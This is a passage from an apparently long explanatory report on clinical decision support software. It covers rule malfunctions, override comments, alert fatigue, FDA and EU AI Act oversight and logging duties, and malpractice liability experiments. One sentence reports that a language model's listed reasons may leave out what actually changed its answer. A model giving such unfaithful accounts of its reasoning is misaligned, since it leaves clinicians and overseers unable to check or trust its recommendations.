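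Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who search the bowel for growths, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The study covered several centres, but it was observational, so the researchers did not randomly assign exposure to AI. In such a study, a fall in detection after AI is introduced could reflect lost skill, a heavier workload or patients with fewer growths to find.

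A stronger test would randomly assign some clinicians to use the software for several months and others to work without it, then switch it off for everyone and compare their errors. Penda's tool could support such a test because it can keep checking visits without showing the clinician the results. Independent reviewers would still need to judge the care, since a count of hidden red alerts would favour clinicians who had learned to write notes that don't trigger them.

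## Incident reports, interviews and surveys

Trials and hospital logs count events that researchers decided in advance to record. If an alert stops appearing without notice, there is no override to count. Incident reports can reveal such faults, and interviews and surveys can suggest why clinicians follow advice they doubt or close an alert without reading it.

Incident reports, interviews and surveys cannot provide a rate of harm. Suppose staff at one hospital report half of its 20 software faults a year, while staff at another report a tenth of its 50. The first hospital files 10 reports and the second files 5, so the second looks safer even though it has more faults.

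### Four faulty alerts at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in rule-based alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

| Alert | What broke | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts |
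| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status but left their values blank, so the rule could never fire | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the program handled variables | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | After a server restart, a separate service reported that no drugs were antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

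Users quickly reported the two faults that produced extra alerts. After the upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record contained reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. The faults that stopped alerts from appearing lasted far longer. One of the researchers discovered the amiodarone fault by chance when the alert failed during a demonstration.

The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. The lead alert stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for other ages had continued. To estimate how many alerts were missing or extra, they fitted a line to the alert counts from normal periods, allowing for the long-term trend and quieter weekends. For amiodarone, the line predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but only 23,519 appeared.

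These are counts of alerts, not patients, and they don't show how many children missed a lead test, since doctors may have ordered it without a reminder.

A sudden change is easy to see on such a plot, but the number of amiodarone alerts fell slowly. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, and new patients did not qualify for the alert until they had taken it for a year. A hospital could catch this kind of fault sooner by regularly entering a test patient who should trigger the alert.

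It was also hard to find out what had happened to the lead rule. The manual change log had no entry for it since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to compare the rule before and after the change. An audit record with the version of every rule would have made the backups unnecessary for this comparison.

Other hospitals have similar problems. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the researchers' survey, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. The researchers recruited the officers through a professional mailing list, so the answers do not represent all US hospitals. Wright, Ai and colleagues later found that code changes, upgrades and transfers between computer systems caused similar faults across organizations (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018).

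### Override comments as fault reports

In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) used clinicians' free-text override comments to look for faulty rules at Partners HealthCare, the Boston health system that includes Brigham and Women's.

From May 2015 to March 2017, 282 rules produced alerts there, and 120 of them received at least 10 comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the findings.

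| Finding | Rules |
|---|---|
| Broken: at least one alert contradicted the rule's stated logic | 62 |
| Worked as written but ignored important information in the chart | 13 |
| No fault found | 45 |

The comments exposed a problem in 75 rules, more than a quarter of those in use. A rule counted as broken if it produced even one wrong alert, so many of the 62 broken rules may have worked correctly most of the time.

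Some comments pointed directly to the cause. One alert was meant to warn of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but clinicians objected that the potassium was normal. The reviewers found that the alert also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Correcting this cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule requested blood tests for patients whose only cyclosporine was in eye drops, which do not require such tests. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how a drug is given, some of which suppressed alerts that should have appeared.

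A hospital with too many comments to read could start with those that show frustration. Aaron and colleagues ranked decision support rules by the share of their comments that contained signs of frustration, and 16 of the top 20 rules had a fault. A random choice of 20 rules would have found about 12 faulty ones. Ranking the rules by how often clinicians commented found only 8, probably because many comments explain a clinical decision. The researchers built their list of words that signal frustration from the same hospital's comments, so it may work less well elsewhere.

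Comments are useful only if clinicians write something informative. Alsaidan and colleagues found free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides at the Riyadh hospitals, and most of those entries were meaningless. Clinicians also cannot comment on an alert that never appears, such as the lead alert. Monitoring firing rates can reveal this kind of failure, but it may miss a rule that has been wrong since its first day, because the rule's rate never changes.

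Using both methods doesn't give a reliable total of faulty rules. Suppose comments reveal 30 faulty rules, firing rates reveal 20, and 10 appear on both lists. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60, leaving 20 undiscovered. But the methods tend to find different kinds of fault, and neither can detect some faults, so the true number could be quite different.

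### From a comment to a corrected rule

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center act on comments. Staff review override comments every working day. Each alert also has three faces, from smiling to frowning, that open a feedback form, and the software immediately emails any written feedback to the team.

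In one case, a clinician wrote that a patient awaiting heart surgery had "already received beta blocker", although the alert indicated that the patient had not. The table uses this case to set out a full review loop and adds some of the tests that Wright and colleagues recommended after the Boston faults.

| Step | What the team does | In the beta-blocker case |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Store the comment with the alert's version and inputs | The clinician's comment arrives with the alert |
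| Check | Compare the rule's inputs with the patient's chart at that time | The patient had received carvedilol, a beta blocker, twice in 24 hours |
| Diagnose | Decide whether the logic, data, timing, wording or recipient is at fault | The rule's list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol |
| Correct | Fix the rule and look for the same fault in others | The team added carvedilol to the list |
| Test | Have a different analyst run cases that should and should not trigger the alert | A patient without any beta blocker must still trigger it |
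| Follow up | Monitor the firing rate and reply to the clinician | Alerts fell by 97% |

The search for similar faults matters because Aaron and colleagues had already found carvedilol missing from a different rule. The tests are also important, as a 97% fall in alerts does not by itself prove that the correction worked; a mistake that disabled the rule would have stopped all the alerts.

Quick feedback can limit the damage from a bad release. One of the two organizations changed an anaesthesia alert to fire for every adult, so that staff could take a screenshot, and then accidentally released that version. Negative feedback arrived within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

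Some complaints about alerts can be addressed without changing the logic that triggers them. Clinicians who disliked a set of sepsis alerts could not see why the alerts had appeared, so the team added the relevant risk factors and results to the message. The alerts remained just as frequent, but clinicians reportedly found them more useful.

The cause may also lie outside the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that overrides of an infection-control alert at Mayo Clinic rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error or recent change in the alert's logic, but interviews with clinical staff pointed to other causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

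Rubins and colleagues' process did not cover predictive models, and it would be harder to apply to a language model. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and any rewording of the model's instructions would need a new test on stored cases, as with Penda's tool.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that criticized the product. According to Healthcare Dive, the documents were slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented in June and July 2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and questioned how IBM had built the system's content.

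*IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarizes criticism that IBM engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and relied on the recommendations of a few specialists instead of guidelines.

IBM disputed the report, telling Fortune (2018) that the claims were "not an accurate or timely representation" of the product. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM also said the recommendations were based on data from real patients, covered 13 cancers and were in use at 230 hospitals worldwide.

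Hypothetical cases can be a reasonable choice because they let developers cover combinations of disease and treatment that a hospital might see once in a decade. But these cases have no patient outcomes, so a system trained on them learns only what the specialists would choose. A test that compares its advice with those same specialists' choices could show high agreement even if the choices were wrong.

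The specialists' preferences may also suit other hospitals poorly. A doctor in another country might have to reject a reasonable recommendation because the drug is unavailable or unaffordable, or because national guidelines recommend another treatment. Such an override would not mean that the software had made a medical error. A hospital considering such a system should ask whose decisions it was trained on and which local guidelines it follows.

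The reports do not show how often the advice was wrong or whether it affected anyone's care. Healthcare Dive reports that no patients died as a result, while Fortune says none were harmed. Fortune's claim is much stronger, and supporting it would require following the patients whose doctors used the system.

### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Clinicians often say they ignore alerts because earlier ones were wrong. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a March 2022 survey of doctors in training at a Pennsylvania teaching hospital. Of the 673 invited, 92 (13.7%) responded, and 80 of these knew about the hospital's sepsis alert. Fifty of the 80 complained of too many alerts. Among the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, 50 said alerts appeared for patients without sepsis, and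 46 said they appeared for patients already being treated.

The low response rate makes these figures uncertain, because annoyed doctors may have been more likely to reply. The 50 who complained of too many alerts were 7% of those invited, but the figure would be 94% if every doctor who didn't reply felt the same way.

The survey is more useful for finding specific design faults. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria, and half of the 67 critics considered this the wrong moment. Doctors could suppress it temporarily by documenting why the patient did not need sepsis treatment, but the screen had no explanation of this. Thirty-six of the 80 did not know how to suppress it, so some of them may have kept closing an alert they could have silenced with one more click.

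Nurses' survey answers also link alert fatigue with intending to override AI alerts. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 of 271 nurses (88.2%) at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. On a scale from 8 to 40, the average intention to override was 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 24, so even nurses with high alert fatigue leaned against overriding on average.

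Part of this association may come from the questionnaire. One of the alert-fatigue items asked whether nurses dismissed alerts without fully reading them, which is close to the outcome the researchers wanted to explain. Only a fifth of the nurses had formal training in the hospital's AI tools, and the researchers had no logs of what the nurses did.

Clinicians may also dismiss an alert because they think someone else should handle it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of blood pressure treatment in kidney disease, primary care clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts. In free-text comments, they often deferred to another physician. Some disagreed with the advice or objected to the interruption.

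Hospitals sometimes keep unpopular alerts to meet regulations or performance targets. Al Wahsh and colleagues examined eight of the most often overridden alerts at Mayo Clinic, and an expert panel linked four of them to regulatory requirements. Staff overrode these four 86–96% of the time. In the United States, a national pay-for-performance measure for sepsis care also gives hospitals a financial reason to prompt staff about it. Hijjawi and Ssentongo did not ask whether this incentive affected how doctors responded to the alert.

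### Why clinicians follow advice they doubt

Fear of blame could make a doctor follow a suggestion that seems wrong. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a 2025 study of care for people with several long-term conditions, 3 of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. Two thought that AI could help them document and defend their decisions. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study on psychiatry, reports a similar worry about disagreeing with a tool that flags suicide risk. Interviews like these can identify a concern but cannot show how common it is.

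In an experiment reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), US laypeople and German physicians judged a fictional doctor more favourably for accepting than for rejecting AI advice that matched standard care. When the AI recommended non-standard care, whether the doctor accepted the advice made no meaningful difference. Doctors may therefore have reason to fear rejecting standard advice, but less reason than the interviews suggest to fear rejecting non-standard advice, although real courts may judge differently.

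Surveys may also overstate doctors' independence. According to *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review, most physicians say they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgment if it conflicted with an AI recommendation. Yet clinicians in the earlier experiments often accepted wrong advice. Both findings can be true, because a doctor who reads the advice first may never form a conflicting opinion.

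### Permission to override and the power to do so

A nurse may be allowed to question an alert but unable to stop the treatment it triggers. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described such a case to reporters, according to Euronews' *AI in the hospital can generate false alarms and dangerous advice* (2025). The hospital's AI system flagged a newly arrived patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have collected in her lungs.

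Scientific American reports that the charge nurse told Hart to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. OR Manager (2025), summarizing an Associated Press article, reports that a physician then intervened and prevented possible harm.

These accounts do not include the patient's chart or the system's log. The AI Incident Database's entry for *AI enters the exam room* (2026) is based on the Scientific American article and describes the alert only as "purportedly" AI-generated. The case therefore cannot establish how often such conflicts occur, but it illustrates why a log of the final order might not be enough. If the physician chose a different treatment, the log would contain the physician's override but not the nurse's objection or the pressure to comply.

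Suppose a nurse has an order to give Mrs. Lind dabigatran and notices that the patient's creatinine is 1.9 mg/dL. The software lets the nurse enter a concern, but only a doctor can change the order. If the doctor is in surgery for two hours and the hospital penalizes late doses, the nurse can do little to protect the patient beyond entering the concern.

A hospital could let nurses hold a dose while they contact a doctor. It would need to name a second doctor in case the first does not answer, and exempt the hold from any late-dose penalty. The audit record should store the nurse's hold separately from the doctor's final decision.

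A hold can also cause harm. Hijjawi and Ssentongo cite an estimate that deaths from sepsis rise by about 8% for each hour treatment is delayed. A nurse in Hart's position should therefore hold only the fluids and continue with blood tests and other urgent care until a doctor arrives.

Formal powers may not help if staff are afraid to use them. In the Romanian survey, nurses who felt less able to speak up in their teams reported a stronger intention to override AI alerts. Clej and colleagues suggest that overrides may become automatic or hidden in such teams. If so, a hospital that discourages open disagreement could have more overrides and fewer explanations of what was wrong with the alerts.

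### Reports from safety bodies

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England. Its recent reports cover the software around AI decision support more than the advice the AI gives. HSSIB's *Patient safety issues associated with electronic patient record (EPR) systems* (2025) reviewed earlier investigations involving electronic records. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to patient safety, watchdog warns* reports that the review covered 63 investigations from 2018 to 2025 and found that risks persisted despite national efforts to reduce them. In one case, a four-year-old girl's prescription for a blood-thinning drug had the wrong dose.

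In May 2026, HSSIB published an investigation of electronic prescribing. Its *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* explains that hospitals often share safety lessons through informal networks, so a warning may not reach every hospital with the same fault. Many hospitals also lack the staff and skills to assess these risks. One hospital's review could add a drug missing from a rule while the same rule kept failing at other hospitals.

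*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which says that NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against England's health service, has received its first negligence claims in which AI use may have been a factor. The number of such claims would not measure harm, because a claim is an allegation and many injured patients never make one.

HSSIB has also opened an investigation into AI tools that listen to consultations and write clinical notes. These tools do not recommend treatment, but software that does could use a note containing an error. Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation* says the investigators will examine how the tools may contribute to harm and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

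## What the law requires of records and clinician review

In the United States, some decision support software needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, provided clinicians can check the reasons for its suggestions themselves. In the European Union, comparable software will have to keep logs and let a person reject its output, but those duties do not apply yet. If a patient is harmed, courts usually ask instead whether the clinician acted reasonably.

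### The four US criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
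2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The guidance is not binding. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version. In the new version, FDA moved the question of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, but the National Law Review noticed that a reference to urgency remained under the third. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a small correction that deletes a leftover reference of this kind.

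### Images, single recommendations and urgent decisions

Software that analyses a scan fails the first criterion, even if the analysis is simple. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so software can read it and still qualify. A single laboratory result is also medical information, but frequent repeated measurements can form a "pattern". FDA treats serial readings of troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours as a pattern. Mrs. Lind's three eGFR results over two years would probably count as separate results, although FDA acknowledges a continuum.

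Under the third criterion, software should offer options rather than direct the clinician. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, considers the new guidance more relaxed about single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This is sensible, because requiring several options would encourage developers to add poor ones. But software using Mrs. Lind's old eGFR of 52 could present one option as clearly right when her doctor has several to weigh.

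FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. It reasons that a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events may therefore escape enforcement, while software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. A sepsis alarm is a device function even if it uses only ordinary record data, which seems to cover many of the sepsis alerts described earlier.

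In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington objects that FDA still has not explained which decisions are "time critical". The National Law Review adds that the term could cover many health care settings.

### Two versions of Mrs. Lind's system

One version of her system analyses the CT, and another reads the radiologist's report. The report-based version could help her doctor choose a drug in the emergency department, or help a ward doctor review that choice before she goes home. The table applies FDA's criteria to each use:

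| Criterion | Analyses the CT | Reads the report in the emergency department | Reads the report before discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image or signal analysis | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Uses medical information | Fails, because FDA does not count the scan itself | Meets | Meets |
| Recommends without directing | Probably fails if it states that a clot is present | Meets if it lists suitable options | Meets if it lists suitable options |
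| Allows independent review | Cannot rescue the exemption | Probably fails because treatment is urgent | Meets if the doctor can see the inputs and the basis |
| Likely status | Device | Probably a device | Probably exempt |

Two of FDA's stroke examples support the middle column. In both, software reads a radiologist's findings and then indicates a specific drug or a transfer to another hospital. FDA classifies both as devices because the output is specific and the decision is urgent. Mrs. Lind's system differs because it lists several drugs, but her treatment is also urgent.

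In FDA's examples, software that reads a report of low bone density and lists follow-up options can be exempt from device regulation. Similar software used after a mammogram is a device if the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether its training data resemble the doctor's patients, or which variables most influenced the advice.

A product can combine exempt and regulated functions. The rule that removes dabigatran when kidney function is low resembles another of FDA's exempt examples, a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. The dabigatran rule could remain exempt even in a product whose image model is regulated as a device.

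The type of input is only a rough guide to how dangerous the software is. A mislabelled creatinine of 0.9 would distort the output in all three uses in the table, and the discharge version could recommend dabigatran without any FDA review of the software. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore ask for the developer's tests and run its own.

### Whether a doctor can review a language model's basis

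FDA does not exclude AI from the exemption. It asks developers to describe the software's purpose, inputs, method, training data and validation in plain language, even if the software is complex or secret. For each patient, the output should identify missing or unexpected data and give the clinician the information needed to judge the recommendation. FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that this works. Covington nevertheless lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, and the examples in the guidance do not settle how a language model could meet the fourth criterion.

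"Basis" is ambiguous because it can mean either the evidence for a suggestion or whatever led the model to its answer. Mrs. Lind's doctor can review the evidence by checking the date of the creatinine, repeating the calculation and opening the guideline, but cannot review what led the model to its answer by reading the screen. FDA's mammogram example requires the variables that influenced the recommendation, which suggests that the agency wants at least some information about what led the model to its answer.

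A language model can easily list such variables, but the list may leave out what changed its answer, as in the earlier experiment with planted hints. A strict reading of the criterion would therefore exclude many language models, while a loose reading would accept a suggestion even if its citation had no effect on what the model suggested. The design in which a language model selects a coded rule comes closest to satisfying both readings, because the doctor can read the rule and check the values it used.

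The statute also concerns what the developer intends, and clinicians may not review the software's suggestions as intended. If a hospital's log shows that doctors accept most suggestions within four seconds, the software does not automatically become a device, but the hospital has good reason to doubt that anyone is reviewing the basis for those suggestions.

### US transparency rules and state laws

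A separate US rule, the health department's 2024 HTI-1 rule, requires developers of certified health record software to give users specified facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as the intended use, training data and test results. These facts can help a hospital decide whether a model suits its patients, but they do not explain an individual suggestion. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider reduction in its rules. The requirements do not change until the department makes the proposal final, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on these disclosures.

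Some states directly regulate how clinicians use AI. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. A 2025 Illinois law on psychotherapy bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

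Both laws leave the decision to a professional, but a duty to review does not by itself protect that professional from discipline for the decision. A nurse whose manager orders her to follow an alert, as in Adam Hart's account, needs that protection if she refuses.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "providers", who develop a high-risk system or market it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use it, such as hospitals. AI software that is a medical device generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

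Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. Under the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers.

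Logs kept for only six months may be gone before an investigation begins. Suppose Mrs. Lind bleeds in the second month and her family makes a claim after a year and a half. The provider must keep its technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator could still learn how the software was designed. But if the hospital and the provider had deleted their logs after six months, nobody could prove that the software received a creatinine of 0.9. A hospital should keep these logs for at least as long as patients can bring claims, subject to privacy law.

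The logging article also sets out what logs are for, such as detecting risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't list in detail what medical software must record. A log might therefore comply without recording what appeared on the doctor's screen or why the doctor rejected it, though a full audit record should include both.

Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This addresses part of the problem of models that change their own data. But in van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the model caused harm without any retraining because doctors followed its predictions.

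### The power to disregard, override or reverse

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, those people must be able to interpret a system's output correctly and to "disregard, override or reverse" it. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar.

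Mrs. Lind's doctor could disregard a suggestion to prescribe dabigatran, order heparin instead, or cancel the dabigatran order later. The control is useful only if it works before the nurse gives the drug.

A hard stop that nobody can override in a high-risk system would be difficult to reconcile with this article. But the Act does not necessarily require that every doctor be able to override it. A hospital might give that power to a senior pharmacist, as long as the pharmacist is available when a patient needs treatment.

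Deployers must choose overseers who have enough training, authority and organizational support, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The nurse in the earlier example, who can only enter a concern, would not qualify. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and, where they control the input data, to ensure that the data are relevant and representative for the system's purpose.

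A hospital can take on the provider's duties as well if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change not foreseen in the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Moving an alert threshold within a range the developer planned for would probably not qualify. Replacing the language model might, since it can change accuracy for individual diseases, as it did in Bao and colleagues' agent.

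### Dates and the position of medical devices

These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
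| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date would apply to most systems like the one Mrs. Lind's hospital uses. Annex III also lists the triage of emergency patients, so the earlier date might apply to software that ranks people in a waiting room.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine what counts as high-risk. Under it, AI used solely for convenience or efficiency does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated product. This could exempt a feature that arranges a scanner's work schedule, but is less likely to exempt diagnostic software that is itself the medical device.

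Device makers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) complained that industrial AI was given an exemption that medical devices were not. Device makers may still have fewer duplicate duties, because the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which requirements it will limit where device law already gives equal or better protection.

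The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the rules on logging and the design of human oversight. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, which sets out the hospital's own duties. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the Commission also proposed a larger change in December 2025, which would make device law the main framework for medical AI. If legislators agree, the duties that apply in 2028 could differ from those in the current text.

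### Liability for following or rejecting advice

To win a malpractice suit in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Decision support software changes the evidence about whether there was a breach. Wrong advice from the software does not excuse the clinician who follows it, nor is it automatically negligent to reject correct advice.

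If Mrs. Lind's doctor relied on that morning's creatinine of 0.9, the decision might look reasonable, because nothing on the sample revealed the mix-up. The decision would be harder to defend if the screen also showed an eGFR of 28 from four months earlier. The laboratory that mislabelled the sample and a developer whose software hid the earlier result could each share the blame with the doctor.

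US juries usually decide whether care was reasonable after hearing experts from both sides, while German courts rely heavily on a court-appointed expert. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* tested both lay and expert judgments by repeating an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer conducted with 2,000 US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after receiving a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

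The study's main comparison is between accepting and rejecting advice. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives non-standard care, so that comparison mixes two effects. Sorting the same averages by the care the patient received separates them:

| Care given | AI's advice | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
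| Standard | Different | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Same | 5.16 | About 6.06 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Different | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The paper prints one German physicians' average as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale. Its confidence interval implies about 6.06.

US laypeople rated doctors 0.42 points less reasonable for disagreeing with the AI, whichever dose the patient received. Even a doctor who gave standard care was rated lower if the AI had advised against it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, a doctor who rejected the advice lost 0.42 points for disagreeing but gained 0.29 for giving standard care. These effects largely cancelled out, so accepting and rejecting such advice received similar ratings. For German physicians judging standard care, the difference of 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

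Participants leaned towards finding the doctor reasonable in every version, with all the averages above the scale's midpoint. The researchers excluded 2,153 of the 4,961 participants under rules they had set in advance, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey. They tested only one invented case.

### Mock jurors and missed brain bleeds

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common type of disagreement, in which a radiologist misses something that the software finds. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and in another an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied what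 the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The university gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the mock jurors were told | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. A correct AI result raised the share of people who sided with the patient by almost 20 percentage points compared with no AI. Bernstein suggests that people imagine AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes.

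Error rates are also relevant evidence. If the earlier embolism software ran on every chest CT, 84 of every 100 alerts would be false, and a radiologist would be right to dismiss them. A jury hears about the one correct alert that the radiologist dismissed, and it knows how the case ended. Without the error rate, it may think the warning was far clearer than it was.

In March 2026, the group published a follow-up in *Nature Health*. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after the AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-percentage-point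 difference is about 11 to 33 points.

In this scenario, the second reading led to the same mistake and did not help the patient, but the mock jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for a more careful process. The study does not show whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

These experiments measure first reactions to a short written case. Real jurors hear experts, see the scan and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The numbers are better evidence that AI results can change how people assign blame than they are of how often radiologists would lose in court.

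### Whether logging discourages overrides

A log gives lawyers a record of every rejected warning. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to lead to unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety for patients.

Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. Suppose a radiologist rejects 200 alerts in a year, is right about 196, and is sued by one of the other four patients. The court examines that override, while the 196 correct ones lead to no claim. A radiologist who knows this might start recommending a follow-up scan whenever the software raises an alert.

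Keeping no override log would not necessarily protect the radiologist. According to the review *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. A lawyer could then see that the software marked the bleed but not why the radiologist disagreed. A short reason written at the time, such as "same finding on last year's scan, unchanged", would help. A complete log could also supply the software's local error rate, which made mock jurors more lenient in the Brown experiment.

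Logging may discourage some overrides, but neither juror study tested this, because their participants judged a radiologist and did not treat patients. Any effect probably depends on how clinicians expect the record to be used. They have less reason to fear the log if their hospital samples both accepted and rejected suggestions and treats justified overrides as good care than if it ranks them by override rate.

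A hospital could test this by having a safety team review the override reasons of a random half of its clinicians and give them feedback that recognizes correct overrides as well as mistakes. The hospital would keep every override from both groups in the audit record. Independent reviewers would then count how many wrong suggestions each group rejected and how many correct ones it followed.
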